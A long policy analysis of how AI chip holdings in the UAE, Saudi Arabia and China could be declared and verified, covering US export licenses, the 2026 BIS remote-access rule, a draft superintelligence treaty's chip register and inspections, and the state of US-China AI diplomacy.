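| Approved buyers in the UAE | Company names | G42's and Core42's addresses, which the rule leaves out |
| Quantities | The 2025 ceilings for G42 and Humain | Chips delivered |
| Security terms | Their general subjects | Most of the text, and any audit results |
| Customers | Nebius, at Oxagon | The American client for 50 MW of Humain's planned chips |

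Even the public ceilings are ambiguous, because "GB300", like "GB200", can mean either one processor or a unit of two. A ceiling of 35,000 GB300s is about 88,000 H100-equivalents if each is one processor and about 175,000 if each is a unit of two. Humain now plans to install 6,000 NVIDIA B300 chips and then about 21,000 newer Vera Rubin chips. That is fewer than 35,000 chips, but the Rubin chips are much faster, so the order could still exceed the ceiling if Humain has no further license.

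Microsoft has been more precise, announcing in November 2025 that its licenses for the UAE covered chips equivalent to about 81,900 of NVIDIA's older A100s, or roughly 26,000 H100s.

### One shipment, from license to server hall

Humain's 6,000 B300s were due to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026. They would fill 750 servers and draw 14 MW. Humain's license terms are confidential, so the later steps below are those such a license would normally require.

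| Step | Who reports | Who checks | What would reveal diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | The seller, who names the buyer and the use | BIS and other American departments | A front company posing as the buyer |
| Export | The seller, who keeps shipping records | BIS, and American customs if the goods leave from the United States | More chips shipped than licensed |
| Arrival | The importer and the freight company | Saudi customs | Fewer chips arriving than leaving |
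| Installation | Humain | The seller or American officials, if the terms allow visits | Missing serial numbers |
| Use | Humain and its customers | The seller, through customer checks | A customer with hidden Chinese owners |

Many AI servers ship directly from factories in Taiwan or Mexico. American rules still apply to them, but there may be no American customs record, so BIS would depend on the seller's files.

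Suppose someone removes 60 of the 750 servers between the airport and the data hall, and Humain reports that all 750 are running. The site would draw about 1.1 MW, or 8%, less power than expected, which is far too small a difference to show up in an estimate from satellite images. An inspector who compared serial numbers with the seller's list would find the shortfall in a day, as long as she also saw the servers running, because an empty case in a rack looks the same as a working server.

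A tenant might find the shortfall even sooner. If an American company rented all 6,000 chips, it would notice that 480 never responded. This is probably the best safeguard in the Gulf system, because a tenant doesn't need an inspector's powers to count the chips it rents. But this safeguard doesn't cover chips that Humain or G42 keep for themselves, and a tenant that wants more capacity next year may prefer to settle the matter quietly.

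A shipment to G42 would skip the first step, because no official has to approve a quantity in advance. The seller must still confirm that the recipient and all end users are on the approved list, screen them against sanctions and keep records, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises. BIS expects the July rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year across all kinds of goods. The American government would have learned from those applications who was buying what before the goods shipped.

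### The evidence on compliance

American concern about G42 centered on its ties to China. In January 2024, the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, citing links to Huawei and other Chinese companies. G42 denied wrongdoing. It soon said it had sold its Chinese investments, and it agreed to remove Huawei equipment. Lunate, another firm that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees, reportedly took over the fund that had held the investments, so the sale may have changed less than it seemed.

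The UAE still has ties to China even though G42 cut its own. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), notes that two Emirati sovereign funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023. Such investments and cloud contracts give Chinese companies contacts through which they could ask for access to chips, but they don't prove that anyone has diverted one.

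G42 waited six months after the May 2025 framework for its first large approval, and the July 2026 rule came eight months after that. These delays suggest that American officials had bargaining power and used it, though some of the bargaining was over Emirati investment in the United States. Morgan Lewis reports that some UAE companies built special compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion.

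There seems to be no public case in which chips approved for G42, Humain or an American company in the Gulf went missing. This is only mildly reassuring, because no government or company appears to have published an audit. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. Park says it isn't clear whether Humain has a similar arrangement.

The American government also has reasons not to investigate too closely. EnterpriseAM reports that an Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the deal influenced the chip approvals. Even if it didn't, a third country could reasonably doubt that Washington would publicize an Emirati violation, because the UAE is a military partner and a large investor in American AI companies.

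### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can avoid import controls by renting chips in other countries. A BIS rule against this took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

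The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of 750. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among sites that function as one pool.

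The rule applies to data centers anywhere, including the Gulf. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a new license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for approved buyers, while Morrison Foerster's summary lists only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as additions. The two accounts probably differ because the UAE requirement and its exception date from July. Both were based on a worldwide requirement, which the November rule replaced with narrower ones, so BIS had to keep the UAE on the list by name. Saudi Arabia and Qatar belong to a group of countries that already needed licenses.

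The limit on renting to Chinese companies also applies to the UAE's approved buyers. Under the July rule, approval doesn't override the controls in part 744 of the regulations, which now include this limit. G42 would need a license to give a Chinese developer access to 2,000 H100s, even though it could have imported the chips without one.

The most useful part of the rules for declarations is the duty to identify a data center's customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers must obtain records of a data center's customer checks, including whether Chinese persons indirectly own or control a customer. The control also applies to chips already installed, if their use changes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data center refuses to provide the information, the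 seller is legally presumed to have known of a forbidden use. The shipment then stops, even if the refusal has an innocent explanation. Data centers that already serve Chinese-owned or Chinese-controlled customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

This is closer to a check on the *user* entry than anything in the Chinese system, but it covers only one kind of user. Neither an Emirati intelligence agency in Hall 2 nor a Chinese company with 700 H100s would trigger it. Those 700 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven months at 40% of peak 8-bit speed.

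The same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User program. Created in 2024, the program let a foreign data center qualify for easier imports if it accepted American on-site reviews and regularly reported its chip inventory, which resembled a declaration with inspections. The November rule requires monthly chip reports for American-owned sites in Malaysia and the other four newly listed countries, but the July rule set no such requirement for approved companies in the UAE.

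#### The San Francisco Declaration

In mid-November, the UAE and Qatar also joined the United States and seven other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which covers AI supply chain security. The signatories agreed to work together to stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect infrastructure such as ports and power systems. VOA's list of signatories does not include Saudi Arabia.

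Despite its name, this document states policy and doesn't report what anyone owns. It doesn't appear to require signatories to count chips or receive inspectors. It could still help investigators, for example by making Qatari customs officers more willing to share a shipping record with Singapore. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive AI groupings, so Beijing is unlikely to treat the signatories' cooperation as a neutral check.

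### Why less is hidden than in China

The Gulf monarchies have no stronger tradition of disclosure than China, and their ruling families are more directly involved with the hardware than the Chinese Party leadership is. Outsiders know more about Gulf compute mainly because the Gulf states import their chips. NVIDIA knows what it sold, and American officials can ask the company about it. In China, domestic factories and smugglers supply a large share of the chips, and neither has to report to the US government.

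China now has import conditions too, so they alone don't explain the difference. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling certain chips to China. Recipients must check customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of those to American customers. These conditions are public, unlike the confidential ones for Humain. But they cover only part of China's chip stock, while similar conditions in the Gulf cover most of the chips that matter.

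A large cluster is also easier to detect on a grid as small as the UAE's. The National reports that the country used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, including about 3 TWh in data centers. A cluster that drew 130 MW all year would add 0.7% to the national total and 38% to the data-center figure. In China, it would add only about 0.01% to the national total. An unexplained load of that size would be difficult to hide from Emirati officials, who plan the power plants and much of the demand together, but foreign analysts would notice it only if someone published the figures.

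Foreign partners also disclose information that the host would not. Nebius and Oracle, for example, are listed companies and must report to investors. Humain announces contracts because it needs tenants and outside investors. These disclosures mostly cover projects whose backers want publicity. If the Emirati armed forces bought a cluster for a mountain site, there would be no tenant to announce it.

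### If the supplier changes

The Gulf system depends on American companies having the best chips. EnterpriseAM finds that no rival yet matches NVIDIA's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals. Huawei could supply a Gulf state without American approval, but it makes far less AI compute than NVIDIA and has plenty of demand at home. A complete switch seems unlikely in the next year or two, but a small one is quite possible. If a Saudi ministry installed a few thousand Huawei chips, they would not appear in any of the American records.

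Old records would also quickly become less useful. If a country's compute doubles every year and it switches from American suppliers to others today, its American-supplied chips will make up a quarter of its compute in two years, even if all of them are still running.

In a dispute with the host country, the United States could stop new shipments and withhold software support, but it couldn't switch off every chip already there. Without those benefits, the host would have less reason to send reports or admit visitors. American information about the country's compute would start to go out of date just when relations were bad enough for it to matter.

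G42's position will be tested when its approval expires in April 2027. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the company's status without restructuring it. Saudi Arabia is more exposed, since BIS can revoke its license for a particular product or user. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute, thinks American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other too much for a full reversal. He may be right about the next few years, but a treaty on AI would have to last through several changes of government.

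### From one recipient to all

An American official with NVIDIA's sales records, Humain's reports and a list of serial numbers from a site visit could have strong evidence about Humain. But American law generally keeps license information confidential, so she would need permission to share the evidence before using it in a declaration. Riyadh, NVIDIA and Humain's tenants could all object.

The information would also cover less than a treaty body needs. American officials want to know whether chips have leaked to China or another adversary, while a treaty body would want to know about all the AI compute the UAE has and how large its training runs are. A G42 training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on properly licensed chips would break no export rule, but it would reach the highest limit that any of the four proposals sets.

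Some Emirati compute is located outside the UAE. Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM. Gulf officials are also discussing "digital embassies", servers on foreign soil that would run under the owner's laws. Estonia already keeps copies of government databases in Luxembourg, in a data center that local officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. If the UAE did the same with AI chips, it and the host government would have to agree on which of them declared the chips, and the host might not be able to count them.

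Other countries would also have to trust the government giving the assurance. China would have little reason to accept an American statement that a cluster beside an air base with American troops was purely commercial, and the United States would be just as skeptical if China vouched for Huawei chips in Riyadh.

The UAE has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It also accepted IAEA inspections, including the wider access that helps inspectors look for undeclared activities. South Korean companies then built its reactors at Barakah. The promise to the United States remained in place, but other governments didn't have to rely on it. IAEA inspectors report to an international board, and their rights don't depend on who sold the reactors.

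## What kind of declaration could work where state and firms are entangled?

An agreement on AI compute would need inspectors in China who answer to many governments, as the IAEA's inspectors in the UAE do. Its drafters can't undo military-civil fusion or put the army under a civilian ministry, but they can choose what states have to declare and who checks it. Some of those choices depend much less than others on independent regulators or on employees who dare to talk.

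The most detailed text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Unsurprisingly, it agrees with the earlier study by Scher and Thiergart, since Aaron Scher worked on both. Baker and colleagues, most of them from the research organization RAND, focus on how to monitor chips and leave the choice of rules to governments.

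### Chips and sites instead of owners

The draft treaty would give each state 120 days to submit a register of its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would not have to name the owner or the user. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

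This avoids much of the trouble with military-civil fusion. In the example of the data center with two tenants, the entry for Hall 2 would be 4,000 H100s whether the customer was a technology company or the army institute behind it, and an inspector could confirm it by counting. Nobody would have to decide whether a company with provincial shareholders is private.

Such a register, however, contains nothing about how the compute is used. The draft treaty addresses this gap by regulating the computation directly. A developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before any training run above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about a week. The developer would also have to show inspectors its code and data, whoever the customer was.

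A register of chips is easier for outsiders to check than one of owners, but the state can compile it only if it knows where the chips are. MIIT could probably declare its 52 largest sites quickly, but 120 days is a short time to find every group of three servers. The commentary on the draft treaty considers staged declarations, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but warns that stages would give states more opportunity to hide chips. Stages are probably still better for a government with poor records, because a rushed register would contain many honest errors that inspectors couldn't distinguish from lies.

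A grace period would also help with honest errors. If a ministry can add forgotten clusters without penalty for the first year, it has a reason to keep looking for them. Someone could deliberately hide a cluster and claim to have forgotten it when inspectors got close, so the grace period should cover only corrections submitted before anyone asks about the site.

The draft treaty would also consolidate chips in larger facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger, monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Any cluster above the threshold outside a declared facility would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors who found 300 H100s in a warehouse wouldn't have to establish who owned them or what they were computing. This may be the most useful idea in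 the draft where contracts and company names prove little.

### Compute under a state's control abroad

A register of chips on Chinese territory would leave out much of the compute that Chinese companies use. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The November 2026 US rule on remote access may reduce that share, depending on how strictly Washington enforces it.

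The draft treaty makes each state responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction, so Malaysia would declare a cluster in Johor even if a Chinese company rented all of it. The ban on large training runs covers any organization within a state's jurisdiction, so if a Beijing company carried out such a run in Johor, both China and Malaysia would presumably be responsible for it.

That division seems sensible, but the Chinese government would need to know what its companies rent, and the register doesn't require it to find out. A second list could fill that gap, with each state declaring the capacity its companies own or rent abroad. This list would be the only record of clusters in countries outside the agreement. For clusters in participating countries, inspectors could compare it with the host country's list. Chemical exporters and importers often file figures that don't match, but chips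 should be easier to reconcile because they have serial numbers.

"Control" would need a definition. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese state telecom operator is under Chinese control by any reasonable test, but a private company that rents compute through a Singaporean affiliate could dispute whether that compute is. The United States would face the same dispute with its cloud companies, which run data centers worldwide.

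### Who may read the declaration

The agreement would need a standing exemption from Chinese secrecy law, and that exemption would have to bind the army too. Drafters would then have to decide who may read the declaration and how readers may use it.

Under the draft treaty, the technical body that collects the registers must pass everything to the United States and China. China would therefore give the United States the address and, where available, the serial number of nearly every NVIDIA chip in the country, including the smuggled ones. American prosecutors could trace the smuggled chips to the dealers who sold them. A Chinese company with smuggled chips would then have good reason to hide them from its own ministry, and the ministry would have little reason to look for them.

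A rule against using declared data to enforce export controls would remove much of the motive to hide smuggled chips. Congress would probably hate it, since it would amount to an amnesty for smugglers. But without such a rule, the register might omit most of those chips.

Governments can also exchange declarations without publishing them. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union shared the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons through a classified agreement, according to the commentary on the draft treaty. Such secrecy would make it easier for both armies to take part, but independent researchers couldn't use satellite images to spot buildings missing from a list they had never seen. Publishing the large civilian sites and classifying the rest would let outsiders check part of the list.

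### Watching the declared sites

A register that is accurate when an official signs it can be wrong a week later. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of monitoring, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The last column of the table below applies their analysis to a state-directed economy.

| Layer | How it works | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | The verifier has to trust the chip's maker, which might be Huawei |
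| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware, and the host controls the building |
| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters estimate total activity, and a trusted cluster repeats some of the declared work | Both sides have to agree on a cluster they trust |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations privately | Few people may know, and the state can punish them |
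| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Officials can coach the staff |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers evidence by its own means | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews. Much of the technology has yet to be built, and they expect a determined state could get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress. The last three need no new technology and could start soon.

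That timing is a problem for an agreement with China, because two of the layers that are ready depend on employees. The draft treaty would require states to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers, treat confidentiality contracts as void, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But an engineer in Hohhot would need the government she was accusing to let her leave the country, and the police could impose an exit ban first. The draft also allows a researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, so a state security officer could be in the room. American employees have more protection in ordinary cases, but one who revealed a classified cluster could go to prison too.

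Technical monitoring depends less on people's courage. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's signal, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away by cable. The host reveals only the chip's general location. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it to reply from another device.

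American inspectors would hesitate to rely on a Huawei security feature, and Chinese officials would have the same doubts about one from NVIDIA. Devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem because both sides can examine them, and some could work with existing chips. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one such device, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, in less than two years.

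Inspectors can do a lot without new technology if the host lets them in. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities, according to the draft treaty. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But they assume that leaders on both sides are committed to supporting verification, and a state that wanted to obstruct inspectors would restrict physical access first.

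The draft treaty discourages obstruction by requiring operators to switch off a site's chips if monitoring can't give enough assurance that they are doing only permitted work. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off. In most inspection systems a host gains time by obstructing inspectors, but here it would lose the use of its chips. The rule would be as unwelcome in the United States as in China.

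### Inspecting the suspect ones

The draft treaty would require a state to open a suspect site within 24 hours, whereas the chemical weapons rules allow up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive. Officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The crew emptying Hall 2 would have time to remove only a tenth of its servers, and would have to take them out through the vehicle search.

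But an inspection could start only if the draft's Executive Council agreed by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. Under the chemical weapons rule, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. The draft also requires the inspected state to approve the inspectors, and it allows at most 20 inspections a year in each country. At that rate, inspecting the 100 unexplained electricity customers in the earlier example would take five years.

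Copying the chemical rule would look stronger on paper but might make little difference in practice, because no council vote can get inspectors past Chinese or American soldiers. The other country's ability to stop complying itself could deter a refusal. The agreement could make that threat more precise, for example by allowing one side to restart a fixed number of its own switched-off chips for each inspection the other side refused.

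States would also promise not to deliberately hide anything from each other's satellites. A government could still put a data center inside a mountain and say it was protecting the building from missiles, as Emirati officials could after the Iranian strikes.

### Military clusters

Military sites are the hardest part of any such agreement, for the United States as much as for China. The draft treaty covers them but would let inspectors treat sensitive sites differently, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. According to its commentary, armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and separate rules for them could look unfair.

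A declaration that left out military sites would be much easier to negotiate, but the PLA could then exempt a commercial data hall by taking it over and designating it a base. The United States could do something similar through its cloud suppliers. Amazon plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for government customers. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that could hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 70% of China's official national total for December 2025. Some of Amazon's capacity will go to ordinary computing, but China would have no way to find out how much.

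One compromise would be to allow each army a fixed amount of compute, say 20,000 H100-equivalents, in data centers closed to foreigners. Inspectors outside would count the chips as they arrived and measure the power entering the site, much as Americans once monitored the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk. This would cap each army's secret computing, but the cap is useful only if the limit on training runs is high. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, 20,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. They would need about two years to reach a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but less than a day to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

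Limits on cables might work better with strict rules. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The chips could still run finished models, which output little text, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. A single group of 128 H100s would take about 114 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than three years to reach 10²⁵.

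An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code, and soldiers could cover everything else under managed access. She would still have to enter the building, and later visits or cameras would have to confirm that nobody had added faster cables. Both armies would probably want a right to refuse inspections, like the one American law gives the president over chemical inspections. An agreement that included this right would at least need to limit how many chips each side could exempt, because otherwise each side would call any site it wanted to hide sensitive.

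### The case that state direction helps

State direction also helps with reporting. A government that steers the main firms can order all of them to report in the same format by the same date, as it can with electricity records. The American government would face lawsuits if it tried the same. It might also have to pay owners whose chips it moved into monitored facilities, since the Fifth Amendment requires compensation for private property the government takes.

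China's civil nuclear industry is the closest precedent. State-owned companies dominate it, and the largest, China National Nuclear Corporation, grew out of the ministry that built the country's nuclear weapons. China has nevertheless had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1989, and a further protocol on reporting has been in force since 2002. The government offers a list of civilian facilities, the IAEA selects some, and the operators keep accounts of their nuclear material and admit inspectors.

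This precedent is limited because China accepted safeguards voluntarily. China is one of the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, so it chooses which facilities to offer and can withdraw them. The IAEA doesn't try to establish that China's list is complete. The United States has a similar agreement and excludes activities of direct national security significance. The Chinese case shows only that state-owned operators can satisfy foreign inspectors at facilities their government has chosen.

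Plutonium reporting is a less encouraging example. In the late 1990s, China and eight other countries agreed to send the IAEA yearly figures for their stocks of civilian plutonium. China stopped after reporting its 2016 figures, while it was expanding its capacity to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Because the reports were voluntary, it could stop without breaking a treaty. A compute declaration would therefore need to be binding.

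One objection to the argument that state direction helps is that orders from Beijing don't always work. Bitcoin mining, for example, apparently survived the 2021 ban. Cities with exaggerated compute totals and companies with smuggled chips would have their own reasons to disobey. Electricity records and an amnesty would both reduce this problem, because these cities and companies would be hiding things from the state, which would therefore be on the inspectors' side.

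MIIT would be the natural national authority for compute, but it also sets China's targets for computing power, and like every Chinese ministry it works under the Party. An official who discovered that a project with powerful backers had broken the agreement would have no independent regulator or court to turn to. This matters most for small clusters, because the commentary on the draft treaty relies on domestic authorities to find them, with international inspectors overseeing the search. Inspectors who accompany officials on a search can't make them choose the right building.

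The last objection is that leaders might decide to lie. They could use the same chain of command to have a cluster left out as to have every cluster reported. State direction therefore helps a government find out what compute it has, but gives other governments no extra reason to believe what it reports. Those governments would still need the register of serial numbers, their own instruments and the right to visit.

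### Where diplomacy stands

Nothing public suggests that the United States and China have discussed declaring their chips. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that month and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

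In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue in which the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and warn each other about serious incidents, without committing to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). As of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This channel would fall far short of a declaration, because each side decides what to report and neither can check the other's reporting. It could at least give each government a known office to call, which a national authority would also need.

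Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. His call is compatible with limits on development but doesn't commit China to any. At the summit, Trump promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By contrast, WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that Xi and other Asian leaders have stressed that countries should share AI fairly and regulate it.

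The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He didn't say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two statements are consistent if Trump objects to global institutions but would accept a bargain between two presidents. In that case, the draft treaty's council of two would suit him better than a body like the OPCW, though a few remarks are weak evidence of his position.

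Bessent also said that both presidents want humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two countries therefore have only an unverified oral understanding on military AI, where verification is hardest.

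Chip controls could still upset the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule on remote access, complaining that it violated the two leaders' understandings. But on 24 November the ministry extended its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals, which The Straits Times took as a sign that Beijing wants to keep the trade truce for now.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had hollowed out the summit's agenda. Any progress on AI there is therefore more likely to come from the two presidents than from the G20.
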